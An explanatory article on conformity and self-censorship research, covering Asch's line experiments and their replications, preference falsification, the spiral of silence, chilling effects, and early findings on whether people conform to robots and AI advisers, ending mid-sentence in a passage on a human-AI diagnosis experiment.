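# How AI systems influence the opinions people express, and when people conform to them

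## Conformity experiments and the difference between saying and believing

Conformity is a change in a person's judgment or statement that brings it into line with those of other people. Capuano and Chekroun (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, apply the word even to people who still disagree with the majority they follow. Psychologists have studied conformity in the laboratory since the 1930s, usually by placing one person in a group whose other members give a different answer. Those other members can now be AI systems, which also give advice, suggest the next words of an email, argue about politics and assess job applicants. Many of these systems, including current chatbots and writing assistants, run on a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and produces text. An AI agent is an AI system that acts over several steps, for instance as a participant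 in a discussion.

When a person's stated view moves toward that of a machine or a group, their belief may not have changed. Suppose an employee hears five colleagues praise a plan and then praises it too. An observer can't tell why from the praise alone. The colleagues may have given good reasons, or their number may have seemed like enough evidence. The employee may also still think the plan is poor and want the meeting to end.

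An expressed opinion is what a person says or writes to others, whether or not they believe it. A private belief is what the person holds to be true or right when nobody else will learn of it. Compliance is a change in the expressed opinion alone, while conversion is a change in both. People self-censor when they withhold or soften an opinion to avoid bad consequences they expect. Self-censorship is closely related to preference falsification, which is stating a preference one does not hold because of perceived social pressure, and to the chilling effect, in which surveillance or vague rules can discourage lawful speech. These distinctions are a little too neat, since people often have no settled belief on a matter until somebody asks them.

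### Asch's line experiment

In the best-known experiment on conformity, students compared the lengths of lines. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes it for general readers, and *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) gives the full data. Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom, and the experimenter showed them two cards. One card had a single vertical line. The other had three numbered lines, one of the same length as the single line and two that differed from it by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The students were asked in turn which line matched, and they answered aloud. All but one were confederates whom the experimenter had coached beforehand. The remaining student did not know this, and he sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else answer before he spoke.

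The confederates answered correctly on six of the 18 comparisons, including the first two, which helped to keep the subject's trust. On the other 12, the critical trials, they all named the same wrong line. They spoke firmly but did not argue, stare or act surprised when the subject disagreed.

Asch tested 123 students from three colleges this way. They answered wrongly on 36.8% of the critical trials, while a control group of 37 students, who wrote down their answers with no majority against them, erred 0.7% of the time. Subjects varied widely. About a quarter never gave a wrong answer, more than a quarter gave eight or more, and six people followed the majority on all 12 trials.

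Most answers were therefore correct, but retellings often leave this out. According to The Psychologist, Griggs reviewed 20 textbooks and found that 16 gave the share of subjects who yielded at least once (75%) and none gave the share who defied the majority at least once (95%).

Asch also varied the number of people opposing the subject. Subjects erred on 3.6% of critical trials against one opponent, 13.6% against two, and 31.8% against three. Adding more opponents made little difference, and a majority of 15 produced errors on 31.2% of trials. Whether the majority was unanimous mattered much more than its size. When one other person in the room gave the correct answers, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. Even a dissenter who always chose a worse line than the majority did brought errors down to 9%. If an ally answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, the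 subject's errors rose to about the level of people who had never had an ally. They rose less if the ally left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean.

The experimenters interviewed each subject after the session, and Asch used the interviews to distinguish three forms of yielding. A few people seemed unaware that they had yielded, though Asch doubted that they saw the lines differently and thought the distortion was in their judgment. Others saw the lines correctly but decided that their own eyes must be wrong. One student described himself as "Visually sure I was right, judged that I certainly was wrong." A third group knew the right answer and did not much care whether the majority was accurate, but gave the wrong number because they could not bear to stand out. Only this third group clearly fits the definition of compliance.

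One 18-year-old showed the opposite mismatch. He resisted on all trials but one, yet told the interviewer that the others were probably right. He said he had kept to his own answers because the experiment required an accurate answer. A count of wrong answers does not show that his private belief had changed, or at least weakened.

Asch tested how much of the effect depended on having to speak in front of the others by having 14 subjects write their answers down. Each subject arrived to find the group already at work, and the experimenter made an excuse for having him write while the majority went on answering aloud. The error rate fell to 12.5%, about a third of its usual level. No subject made more than six errors or followed the majority to its most extreme choices.

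Asch's data do not support the conclusion that two thirds of his effect is compliance and one third conversion. There were only 14 people, which Asch thought too few for a conclusive statistical comparison with the main experiment. All but one of them also assumed that the experimenter would check their sheets against the majority's answers, so they did not think their answers were fully private.

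### Evidence and approval

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard argued that Asch's procedure mixed two kinds of influence. Under informational influence, a person follows others because their view seems a good guide to what is correct, while under normative influence, a person follows them to be liked or to escape disapproval or punishment. Asch's participants were exposed to both. The seven other people in the room appeared to have normal eyesight, so their answers were evidence about the length of a line, but they might also think a dissenter odd.

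To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard had people judge Asch's lines in a different setting. Their 101 subjects, psychology students at New York University, made two series of 18 judgments, one with the lines in view and one from memory just after the lines were removed. Of these 36 judgments, 24 were critical trials. In the face-to-face version, each subject sat with three confederates, much as in Asch's experiment, and made 7.08 errors on average.

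In the anonymous version, all four participants were real subjects. They sat behind partitions, unable to see or talk to one another, and answered by pressing buttons. Each had a panel of lights that appeared to show the other three subjects' answers, but an accomplice controlled the lights from a hidden switchboard, and all four subjects had been told to answer as Subject No. 3. Subjects saw the same answers from the "others" as before, but they could no longer see anyone's reactions, and in principle nobody could tell who had given which answer. Subjects now made an average of 5.92 errors.

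Much of the effect remained without an audience, which seems at odds with the steep fall in Asch's small test with written answers. Deutsch and Gerard took the remaining errors as a sign of informational influence, since people who judge lines alone make hardly any. They also acknowledged that many subjects had not understood that their answers were untraceable. Some normative pressure probably remained in the anonymous booths, so the 5.92 figure overstates the effect of informational influence alone.

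In another version, the experimenters kept the anonymous setting but told subjects that they belonged to one of 20 competing groups. Each member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of tickets to a Broadway play, and every individual mistake would count against the group. Errors more than doubled, to 12.47. Seven of the 15 subjects mentioned, without prompting, a feeling of obligation to the others, which nobody did in the version without a prize. The prize might also have made the other players seem more careful and hence more believable, but Deutsch and Gerard argued that subjects in both versions had the same grounds for thinking the others able and willing to judge correctly. If that is right, the reward for accuracy made people less accurate because it made them feel obliged to their group.

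Commitment, by contrast, reduced conformity. When subjects in the anonymous setting wrote down their own judgment before seeing the lights, on a sheet they would sign and hand in, average errors fell from 5.92 to 1.38. Errors were just as low with unsigned sheets (1.37). Deutsch and Gerard guessed that ink on paper may still have felt like something others might read. Writing on an erasable toy pad, wiped after every trial, reduced errors less (to 3.90).

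Deutsch and Gerard also briefly considered machines. They imagined someone who judges which of two lines is longer and then learns that "a measuring or computing machine", which experience has shown to be infallible, gives a different result. The person might well change the answer, but it would make little sense to call the influence normative, because a machine does not approve or disapprove of anyone. Experiments can test whether people treat later machines as instruments or as company. *Social Conformity in Immersive Virtual Environments* (Kyrlitsias, Michael-Grigoriou and colleagues, 2020), for example, put people in Asch's position with computer-generated figures as the majority.

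Informational and normative influence are reasons people shift their opinions, while conversion and compliance describe how deep the shift goes. As a rule of thumb, informational influence leads to conversion and normative influence to compliance. OpenTextBC's textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* presents private acceptance, a real change of opinion, as the normal result of informational influence. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) cites Serge Moscovici's argument that majorities produce compliance, because people who fear ridicule or ostracism adopt the majority view in public and keep their own in private. The pairing does not always hold, however. A person who repeats a popular opinion for approval may end up believing it, and Asch's student who "judged" himself wrong still saw the lines exactly as before.

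### Later replications and political opinions

Bond and Smith collected 133 experiments that used Asch's line task, 97 of them from the United States, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. The average error rate was 29%, ranging from 0% to 60%. Experiments that copied Asch's materials and used live confederates averaged 25%, well below the original 36.8%. Bond and Smith also measured the effect as the gap between people under pressure and people judging alone, divided by the standard deviation of the group under pressure. This standardised difference was 0.92, which is large by the usual conventions of psychology.

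Conformity was higher in countries whose people put the group before the individual, and within the United States it had declined since the 1950s. American subjects also conformed more when the lines were harder to tell apart, and less when the majority belonged to a different group from their own. The experiments being compared differed in many other ways, so these comparisons suggest causes without establishing them.

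In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Asch's experiment at the University of Bern with 210 participants, each placed among five confederates. Each participant completed ten line tasks, six of them critical. Participants who were not paid for correct answers erred on 33% of the critical trials, close to the figure Asch found almost seventy years earlier. The error rate on individual critical trials ranged from 10% to 47%.

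People have little reason to care about the lengths of lines, and one of Asch's subjects, who had followed the majority on every trial, guessed that he would have held out on a political question. Franzen and Mader tested this by asking their participants five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics after the line trials. The confederates answered first. In some sessions they said yes to the first question and no to the other four, and in the rest they did the reverse. When the confederates supported more power for trade unions, 72% of participants said they did too, compared with 29% when the confederates opposed it. For more power for the federal government, the figures were 27% and 3%. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions, which Franzen and Mader call a conformity rate of 38%.

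Because chance decided which answers a participant heard, the 38-point gap estimates the share of people whose answer depended on what the group said (strictly, the share who followed the group minus the share who reacted by saying the opposite). Estimating how many people said something they would not have said alone would require a third set of participants who answered with no group present, which the experiment did not have. Everybody also answered aloud, so the gap describes only expressed opinions. Franzen and Mader add that the questions were moderate and general, and that participants might rarely have thought about them. Some participants may therefore have had little private belief for their answers to contradict.

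An older experiment did include people who answered alone. In the 1950s the psychologist Richard Crutchfield seated subjects in separate booths and gave them false reports of the others' answers. Franzen and Mader report that 19% of those who judged alone agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those who believed the others had agreed. Because the answers were anonymous, fear of the other participants' disapproval is a weaker explanation here than in the Bern experiment. However, the groups were small, with 40 people judging alone and 50 under pressure, and subjects may still have adjusted their answers for the psychologist.

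### Paying people to be right

Asch's subjects may have gone along with the group because they gained nothing by answering correctly. To test this, Franzen and Mader offered about half of their participants one Swiss franc for every correct line judgment, on top of the 20 francs that everybody received. Errors on the critical trials fell from 33% to 25%, or from 1.97 to 1.47 wrong answers per person out of six. Participants who were paid for correct answers therefore still followed the group into an obvious mistake a quarter of the time, though the payments were small and larger ones might have a stronger effect.

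Other experimenters have found that payment can lower or raise conformity. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, gave people eyewitness tasks, such as picking a man out of a line-up, alongside confederates who unanimously gave wrong answers. In the first of their two studies, some of the 90 participants could win $20 by finishing among the most accurate 12%, and the rest had no such incentive. The prize cut conformity by about half, to 15%, on easy versions of the task, but raised it on hard versions.

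The most likely explanation is that payment makes people try harder to be right, which affects conformity differently depending on the task. People who can see the answer look again and trust what they see, while people who can't have good reason to consult others, because an answer that three strangers agree on is better than a guess. Two experiments fit this explanation. In an online experiment by Bhanot and Williamson, described by Franzen and Mader, 391 participants answered trivia questions with the most popular answer displayed, and payments of up to $3 per correct answer made them choose that answer more often. In a small Japanese experiment by Fujita and Mori, conformity about the length of lines disappeared when individuals were paid for their own accuracy, though only ten people were in that condition.

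Andersson and colleagues found that individual payment reduced conformity in forecasts of stock prices, which doesn't fit this pattern because forecasting stock prices is very hard. Franzen and Mader think their result casts doubt on the studies in which money increased conformity. That seems too strong, because judging a line in plain view is a different task from recalling half-remembered trivia, and both findings can be true.

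All of these payments, including Deutsch and Gerard's theatre tickets, rewarded accuracy. Nobody earned anything for agreeing, and dissenters risked only mild discomfort. An employer or automated grader that favoured one opinion would instead reward people for expressing it, and experiments with accuracy payments give no estimate of how many people would comply.

### Telling compliance from conversion

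No instrument reads private belief directly. Researchers can only change the circumstances in which people answer and see whether the answer changes too.

The simplest method is to expose people to the same majority, then randomly assign them to answer in public or in private. Conformity that persists in private may be conversion, while any that appears only in public is compliance. Capuano and Chekroun list several experiments of this type. In one, Aramovich and colleagues had 170 students discuss torture in an online chat. The students conformed more in public than in private, but the majority still influenced the opinions they gave afterwards. Students who held their view as a moral conviction conformed less in both settings.

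Bond and Smith found no significant difference in conformity between line-judgment experiments in which the majority learned the subject's answer and those in which it did not, although they had expected one. But only 14 of their 133 experiments kept the answer from the majority, and they were comparing results from laboratories that used different procedures. An experiment that varies privacy and holds everything else fixed deserves more weight than this comparison.

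A second approach is to ask people for their opinion before and after they are exposed to other views. Mallinson and Hatemi did this with 58 participants and a local political issue. After a face-to-face discussion, 38% changed their initial opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information that contradicted it. Unlike a comparison of group averages, before-and-after ratings show who changed their opinion and what it was at first. They can't alone show that the change was sincere, so it helps to measure something besides the stated opinion. In a mock jury study by Garcia and colleagues, also in Capuano and Chekroun's list, jurors voted before and after a debate, and changes in how they rated the evidence accounted for part of the change in their votes. This suggests that some of the change was sincere, because jurors who only wanted to avoid conflict would have had no need to reconsider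 the evidence.

However, the first rating may reduce the influence that the researcher wants to measure. Deutsch and Gerard's subjects became much harder to sway once they had written an answer down, and a questionnaire at the start of an experiment is a milder commitment of the same kind.

Another test is whether the change in opinion lasts. Once the group has dispersed and nobody is waiting for an answer, people no longer have a motive to comply, so a change that persists for weeks is better evidence of conversion than one measured on the spot. A change that fades is weaker evidence that the person was only complying, because they may have been persuaded and then forgotten the argument or heard a better one.

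Where people fear consequences, researchers can promise anonymity, but the 1955 experiment with anonymous booths suggests that this works only if people believe the promise. Indirect questions remove the need for that trust. In a list experiment, for example, a random half of the respondents sees four harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. The other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one. If the first half averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, then about 30% agree with the sensitive statement, and almost nobody has revealed their own view. However, the method needs a large sample, and it estimates only a share of the whole group, so it cannot identify which individuals hide what they think.

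Asking people whether the group influenced them is of little use. All of Asch's subjects who yielded underestimated how often they had gone along with the group. Capuano and Chekroun summarise five studies in which Pronin and colleagues found that people think they are less easily influenced than their peers.

These difficulties affect the most common and least expensive design, a single survey after the event. Without a comparison group, it cannot show that anything changed. With a randomly assigned comparison group, it can show that an influence moved the average answer. It cannot show whether private beliefs moved or whether the shift would last, and it cannot identify which respondents shifted because nobody recorded their initial opinions. Respondents may also adjust their answers to suit the researcher. Asch suspected that subjects in the suggestion experiments of earlier decades had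 simply given the answers they thought good subjects were supposed to give, and some of his own subjects told him afterwards that they had gone along with the majority so as not to spoil his results.

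## Why people stay silent or misstate their views

People who dissent in a conformity experiment need never see the majority again, but outside the laboratory, people go on living with those who heard them. Employers, neighbours and governments can punish them for their opinions. When many people avoid this by keeping quiet or saying something safer, everyone else gets a false picture of what people think. Economists have tried to explain this as preference falsification, communication researchers as the spiral of silence, and legal scholars as chilling effects.

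### Preference falsification

In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran considers how people decide whether to state a view that others may punish. As Cass Sunstein explains in his review for The New Republic, they weigh how much they care about the outcome under discussion (intrinsic utility), how speaking will affect their reputation (reputational utility), and the satisfaction of saying what they really think (expressive utility).

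In an earlier, mathematical version of the theory, Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, left the outcome out. A person who privately prefers x and publicly declares y receives a total value of

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is the value of being known as a supporter of y. It grows with the number of people who publicly take the same side, because supporters of a cause give each other company and a sense of importance. N is the value of integrity, and it shrinks as y moves away from x. The outcome can be left out because one person's declaration has almost no effect on whether, say, a government falls. So someone who would gain a lot from its fall has no more reason to speak than someone who would gain a little, unless pretending also bothers them more.

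The integrity term, which represents the value people place on expressing their real views, explains why those who dislike a government most turn against it early and its sincere supporters hold out, as some of the Shah's supporters did in Iran even after he had lost power. Without this term, everyone would change sides as soon as it benefited them.

Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before they will. Granovetter (1978) developed the idea using the example of riots, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

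Suppose that ten employees all dislike a new policy. An employee who criticises it alone would lose 10 points of reputation, and the loss shrinks by one point for every colleague who has already criticised it. Pretending to like the policy causes discomfort, which ranges in one-point steps from 10 points for the most troubled employee to 1 point for the least. Employees speak once their discomfort is at least as large as the loss. The most troubled employee speaks alone, so that person's threshold is 0. The loss for the others is now 9 points, which is low enough for the second employee, whose threshold is 1. The loss then drops to 8, the third employee speaks, and so on until all ten have spoken.

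Now lower the second employee's discomfort from 9 points to 8, which raises that threshold from 1 to 2. The first employee still speaks. But the next critic would have to pay 9 points, and nobody left has more than 8 points of discomfort, so the cascade ends with one critic and nine apparent supporters. The group's average discomfort has hardly changed (it was 5.5 points and is now 5.4). How much a changed threshold matters depends on where in the order it falls:

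| Change to the original group | Thresholds | Employees who speak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| First threshold rises to 1 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| Second threshold rises to 2 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| Sixth threshold rises to 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |
| Tenth threshold rises to 10 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |

A small change can lead the rest of the stalled group to join its single critic. If management becomes slightly more tolerant, so that the penalty for speaking falls by one point for everyone, all ten employees end up criticising the policy. A false rumour that two colleagues have spoken has the same effect. It persuades the two employees with thresholds of 2 to speak, which makes three real critics, and the rest follow one by one. Such expectations also drive the outcome in Kuran's model. In one of his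 cases, an opposition expected to have less than 20% support shrinks to nothing, while one expected to have more grows until it includes everybody. In another, nobody calls for change even though a fifth of the population wants it as strongly as anyone can.

A cascade can also stop just before it reaches a group large enough to be safe. Cashman (2026), in *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts*, imagines that one person has signed a letter against an employer's policy and four others agree with the letter. One of the four will sign if their name would be at least the second, another if it would be at least the third, and the last two only if the letter would then have five names. The letter stops at three names because either of the last two would only be the fourth, although if both signed together there would be the five names they need. Cashman proposes collecting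 signatures in secret and publishing them only when there are enough to protect everyone who signed.

The best experimental support for thresholds comes from Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026), whose work Cashman describes. In their experiment, university students voted on whether to let transgender women take part in women's college sports. Attaching names to votes discouraged students from expressing controversial views. Some students could also choose what share of voters had to agree with them before their vote was revealed, and their willingness to be named depended on that share.

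Kuran's own evidence is historical. He argues that people failed to foresee revolutions in Iran and Russia because the discontented had hidden their views from the government, foreign observers and each other. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy ended, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. Lenin predicted in Switzerland early in 1917 that people his age would die before revolution came to Russia. Kuran's *Now out of Never* extends the argument to the Eastern European revolutions of 1989.

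Surprise is weak evidence for this explanation, however, because a revolution would also surprise observers if millions of people really changed their minds within a few months and nobody had measured private opinions or thresholds beforehand. Later accounts don't settle the matter, because people who were content under the old government now have a reason to claim that they always opposed it. Individual episodes can provide stronger evidence. The Soviet Writers' Union voted unanimously to denounce Boris Pasternak over *Doctor Zhivago*, although, by Kuran's account, its members widely admired him and the novel. But examples like this are little help in estimating how widespread preference falsification is, and *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) cites evidence from Frye and colleagues that it may be more limited in autocracies than researchers commonly assume.

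Sunstein raises a more basic objection to calling private preferences true and public ones false. A man who is ashamed of the racist views he got from his family may come closer to what he thinks is right when he speaks in public. People's private views also come from what they have heard others say. Kuran accepts part of this, arguing that it is unpleasant to keep believing something that everyone else calls stupid or offensive, so some people eventually give the belief up. They may then come to believe what they at first only pretended to believe, even if nobody has argued for it. And if nobody voices an objection for long enough, the next generation may never think of it.

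### The spiral of silence

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German political scientist, proposed the spiral of silence in 1974. She thought that people use the media and the conversations around them to keep rough track of which opinions are gaining support. Those who believe their own opinion is losing support fall silent because they fear isolation, while those who believe theirs is gaining support talk more freely. Others then hear the losing opinion less often, think it is rarer than it is, and fall silent too, until only a hard core still voices it.

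Suppose 60 people in a village support a plan and 40 oppose it. If everybody speaks, 60% of the speakers are in favour. If half of the opponents stop talking, that figure rises to 75% (60 of 80), and if ten more stop, it rises to 86% (60 of 70), even though nobody has changed their mind. If instead all 40 opponents speak but only 30 of the supporters do, the opponents look like the majority.

Noelle-Neumann developed the theory from the West German election of 1965. The two main parties had been level in the polls for months, while the public increasingly expected one of them to win. In the last days, 3 to 4% of voters swung toward the expected winner. This swing fits the theory imperfectly, because people voting by secret ballot have no reason to fear isolation. Some voters may have wanted to be on the winning side, and others may have taken the party's apparent popularity as a sign that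 it was the better one.

*The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of .10 between how much support people saw for their opinion and how willing they were to express it. Perceived support therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation in willingness to speak. If researchers split people into equal halves on each measure, about 55% of those who saw more support would be in the more willing half, compared with 45% of those who saw less.

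One likely reason for the low figure is that interest in politics, knowledge and temperament also affect whether someone speaks, and these vary a great deal. Another is that many listeners, such as strangers, cannot isolate the speaker, whereas a relative or neighbour can stop calling. The correlation rose to .34 when participants talked to family, friends or neighbours about obtrusive issues, meaning those that people encounter in their own lives. It did not depend on the number of listeners, and it was no weaker online than offline. The overall relationship is small, but Matthes and colleagues regard it as stronger and more robust than researchers had thought.

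The correlation also tests only one step of the theory, that people speak more readily when they think others agree with them. Causation could partly run the other way, since people who often speak up may hear from those who agree and conclude that they have plenty of support. To observe a spiral, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and show that silence in one period made an opinion seem rarer in the next, and that this led more people to stay silent. A weak effect could add up over many rounds or fade after the first.

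### Pluralistic ignorance

People who fall silent in this way can produce pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group wrongly believe that most of the others disagree with them. A spiral of silence is only one possible cause of this mistake. A spiral can also silence people who know they are in a minority, in which case there is no pluralistic ignorance, at least at first.

Prentice and Miller found that students at an American university were on average less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed their fellow students to be. Over a semester, the men's attitudes, but not the women's, moved toward this imagined norm, so the men had apparently adopted an opinion that the majority did not hold.

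If people stay quiet only because they misjudge what others think, correcting that mistake should help them speak up. In a national survey of about 1,500 young married men in Saudi Arabia, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that 82% supported women working outside the home, but 92% underestimated how many other men agreed. Men who learned the true figure were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service.

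Cashman points out that people may stay silent even when everybody knows a practice is unpopular, because nobody wants to be its first public critic. People who privately agree with a dissenter may even join in punishing them to protect their own standing. In a laboratory study by Willer, Kuwabara and Macy that Cashman cites, people who had conformed under pressure later criticised a lone dissenter in public. Each such attack makes agreement look more widespread and the next dissenter more hesitant.

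### Chilling effects

In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Supreme Court struck down overreaching anti-communist laws partly because of their chilling effect. Legal scholars such as Frederick Schauer later developed this idea into a theory based on deterrence. Suppose a law forbids teachers to "encourage disloyalty". A teacher who wants to criticise a war in class cannot tell whether the law forbids it. The teacher might lose their job for speaking and would lose little by keeping quiet, so they drop a lesson that a court might well have allowed.

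The deterrence account requires people to know roughly what the law forbids and to weigh the risk. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that the account is too narrow and the evidence for it is weak. According to Chen's (2026) book review of Penney's later work, the main objection is that people often know little about the law and don't consistently calculate costs and benefits.

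Penney, a legal scholar and social scientist, proposes that chilling effects are a form of conformity. A vague law or possible surveillance makes people unsure how to behave, so they follow whatever norm seems to apply. Sometimes they censor themselves, but more often, Penney argues, they still speak and act, but more conventionally. An employee who suspects that the company reads staff messages might stop complaining, or might start adding cheerful remarks about management. A count of deleted or missing complaints would not capture the cheerful remarks.

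*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2025) develops this theory at book length. In an interview, *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (Hendrix, 2026), Penney names four conditions that strengthen the effect: people know someone is observing them, they are uncertain about the rules or what happens to their data, the threat is personal, and whoever poses it has power or authority over them. Personal threats have the greatest effect. Knowing that a government monitors everybody influences people somewhat, but having good reason to think it is monitoring them, or a group they belong to, influences them much more.

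Penney also offers an evolutionary explanation, that ancestors who ignored threats and defied their group were less likely to survive. This is hard to test, and the theory doesn't need it. A bigger problem is that almost any change in behaviour could count as conformity to some norm. If surveillance makes activists more defiant, for example, they may be following the norms of other activists. Researchers can draw a definite prediction from the theory only if they establish in advance which norm people have in mind.

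### The Wikipedia study

In June 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden disclosed that the US government was conducting mass surveillance of the internet. In a 2016 study, Penney compared traffic to Wikipedia articles before and after the disclosures and concluded that people had begun to avoid articles on sensitive subjects such as terrorism. Researchers at MIT found a similar change in Google searches for sensitive terms. Penney and Danielle Citron later used both kinds of data to look for a chilling effect after the US Supreme Court's Dobbs decision, which ended the constitutional right to abortion.

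These studies have an important advantage over surveys, because they record what very large numbers of people did when no researcher was questioning them. But nobody randomly assigned readers to hear about the surveillance, so a drop in traffic may have other causes, such as the news moving on or an unrelated change in Wikipedia's total traffic. A comparison with articles that no one would hesitate to open can remove some of these influences, but only if interest in both sets of articles would otherwise have changed in the same way. Traffic counts also can't show whether a few people stopped reading altogether or many people read slightly less.

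Penney sees the result as a problem for the deterrence account, because reading an encyclopedia is legal and hardly any reader could have expected a penalty. A defender of that account could answer that readers lose almost nothing by skipping an article, so even a tiny fear would be enough. The study does not show which of them is right. Penney's theory predicts that people usually respond with conventional speech, but the study measured reading, and a fall in reading is more like silence. Testing that prediction requires evidence from people who did say something.

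### Self-censorship on social media

In *Silence and Noise*, Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) studied both silence and misstatement. They surveyed 390 social media users in the United States about politics, social justice, health, the environment, technology and religion, and interviewed 20 of them. For each subject, participants reported whether they would post their opinion. Those who would post gave both their real opinion and the one they would express, each on a seven-point scale.

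People who thought that more of their contacts agreed with them were less likely to stay silent (odds ratio 0.68, where 1 would mean no relationship). So were people who posted more often (0.58), while those with larger audiences were more likely to stay silent (1.21). Among those willing to post, people who thought that more of their contacts agreed with them tended to have a smaller gap between their private and public opinions. This relationship was weaker (0.88), and audience size had no statistically significant association with the gap.

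One participant said they posted milder opinions about Palestine instead of calling for a ceasefire because they feared being called antisemitic. Another had no strong opinion about the Black Lives Matter movement but posted strong statements about it because his friends expected him to. About 29% of participants reported amplifying their opinions on social media, so a strongly worded post doesn't prove that the person who wrote it feels strongly about the issue.

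When Wang and colleagues asked in an open question why people's posts differed from their beliefs, 59 participants mentioned wanting acceptance and 27 wanted to avoid conflict. Only nine out of 390 mentioned their careers. But Hendrix, who teaches graduate students, has the impression that many of them stay out of political discussion online because they fear for their careers or personal lives. Students about to look for work may well worry more than the average user. Still, people answer an open question with only what first comes to mind, so the count of nine probably understates how many have such concerns.

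The survey collected all its data at one time and relied on self-reports, so it shows associations but not causes. It also excluded cases in which someone's public opinion was the opposite of their private one. The results therefore describe how people soften or exaggerate their views, but not how often people on social media claim to support what they oppose.

### Who goes quiet, and when

Suppose a company announces that it will scan staff messages for "disloyal" remarks but does not define the word. According to the deterrence account, employees who most need their jobs and whose remarks might count as disloyal will go quiet as soon as they hear of the scanning. On this account, a precise definition would reassure most of the others.

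If Penney is right, the change also affects employees who have nothing critical to say, and much of it consists of people saying more, such as extra praise for the company. A precise definition would help by reducing uncertainty, but staff who know the company is watching would still tend to say what it seems to want. A warning addressed to one employee would affect that person more than the general announcement did.

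In Noelle-Neumann's theory, employees respond more to their colleagues than to the company. Those who believe that most of the staff share their views keep talking, and those who feel outnumbered gradually fall silent as they hear fewer people who agree with them. This could happen without any scanning. In Kuran's model, employees with mild objections hide them readily, while those who find pretending hardest keep objecting longest. The resulting calm may last for years and then end within days if a few visible critics push others past the point at which they will speak. Kuran's penalties for dissent come largely from other citizens, whereas a mathematical model by Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest focuses on an authority that punishes dissent.

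An anonymous poll would help tell these explanations apart. It might show that 70% of the staff opposed the scanning. If the spiral of silence had kept them quiet, many should now speak up, because they have learned that they are the majority. Under Kuran's theory, they would speak up only if they also expected enough others to do so, since private agreement protects nobody. Employees who feared dismissal would still have little reason to speak up, because the company could still dismiss them. If they had been conforming to a norm, the poll would make a difference only if that norm came from their colleagues and not from management.

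## Whether people conform to machines

Deutsch and Gerard thought it made little sense to call a machine's influence normative if the machine only displays an answer, because it cannot like, avoid or punish a person for what they say, as colleagues, neighbours and officials can. People may still respond to it as they would to a person. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and other researchers proposed that people treat computers as social actors. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) describes this as mindlessly applying social rules to computers, and people may do it even when they know that a computer has no intentions.

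If people want a machine's approval, they are likely to follow it more when it will receive their answer, and sometimes even when they know it is wrong. If they use it just as evidence, how much they follow it should depend only on how accurate they think it is.

### Robots in Asch's experiment

Several research groups replaced Asch's confederates with robots. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) reviews the best-known attempts. Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity when robots presented their answers and interacted little with the participants. Salomons and colleagues used a different version of the experiment and found that people did conform to a group of robots. Vollmer and colleagues found that children conformed while adults tended to resist.

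The findings disagree partly because the tasks differ in difficulty. Tsuchiya and Baba note that people conform less to robots than to humans in simple perceptual tasks, but follow robots more when the answer is uncertain, such as when judging someone's emotions. Informational influence would produce this pattern. The robots' appearance and behaviour also matter, since human-like robots can produce more normative conformity. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a study of students and a robot that gives a wrong mathematical solution, cites an experiment that separated the two kinds of influence. In that experiment, normative influence came mostly from humans, while computers, robots and humans had similar informational influence.

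Age is another reason, though it may have little to do with robots, since younger children also conform more to people. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes an experiment by Walker and Andrade in which 85% of children aged three to five deferred to a majority of three classmates, compared with 42% of those aged six to eight. Haun and Tomasello found that four-year-olds conformed more when they spoke in public than when they pointed in private, so part of their conformity was compliance. Making the same comparison with robots would show whether children also try to please a machine.

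### Human and AI advice of equal accuracy

Comparing lines of obviously different length is useful for studying social pressure, but people usually consult AI when they are unsure. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people gave equal weight to human and AI advice of the same quality in a task where nobody could be certain of the answer.

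The 60 participants, all from the United States and without a background in computer science, imagined that they were assistant physicians in 52 fictional cases. Each patient had either appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, a bowel disease. Participants learned one symptom and saw earlier diagnoses from one to three fictional clinicians, some human and some AI. According to the instructions, the symptom and every clinician pointed to the right disease 66.7% of the time, and each clinician had independent information. Participants then chose a disease and stated their confidence, from 50% to 100%. They earned 2 pence for each correct choice and 3 pence whenever their confidence was close to the true probability.

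Because every source was equally accurate, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, comes down to counting. A source that is right twice for every time it is wrong doubles the odds of the disease it points to. Zhong and colleagues used the logarithm of the odds, which turns these doublings into sums, and estimated a separate weight for each kind of source. With this experiment's accuracy figures, their model becomes

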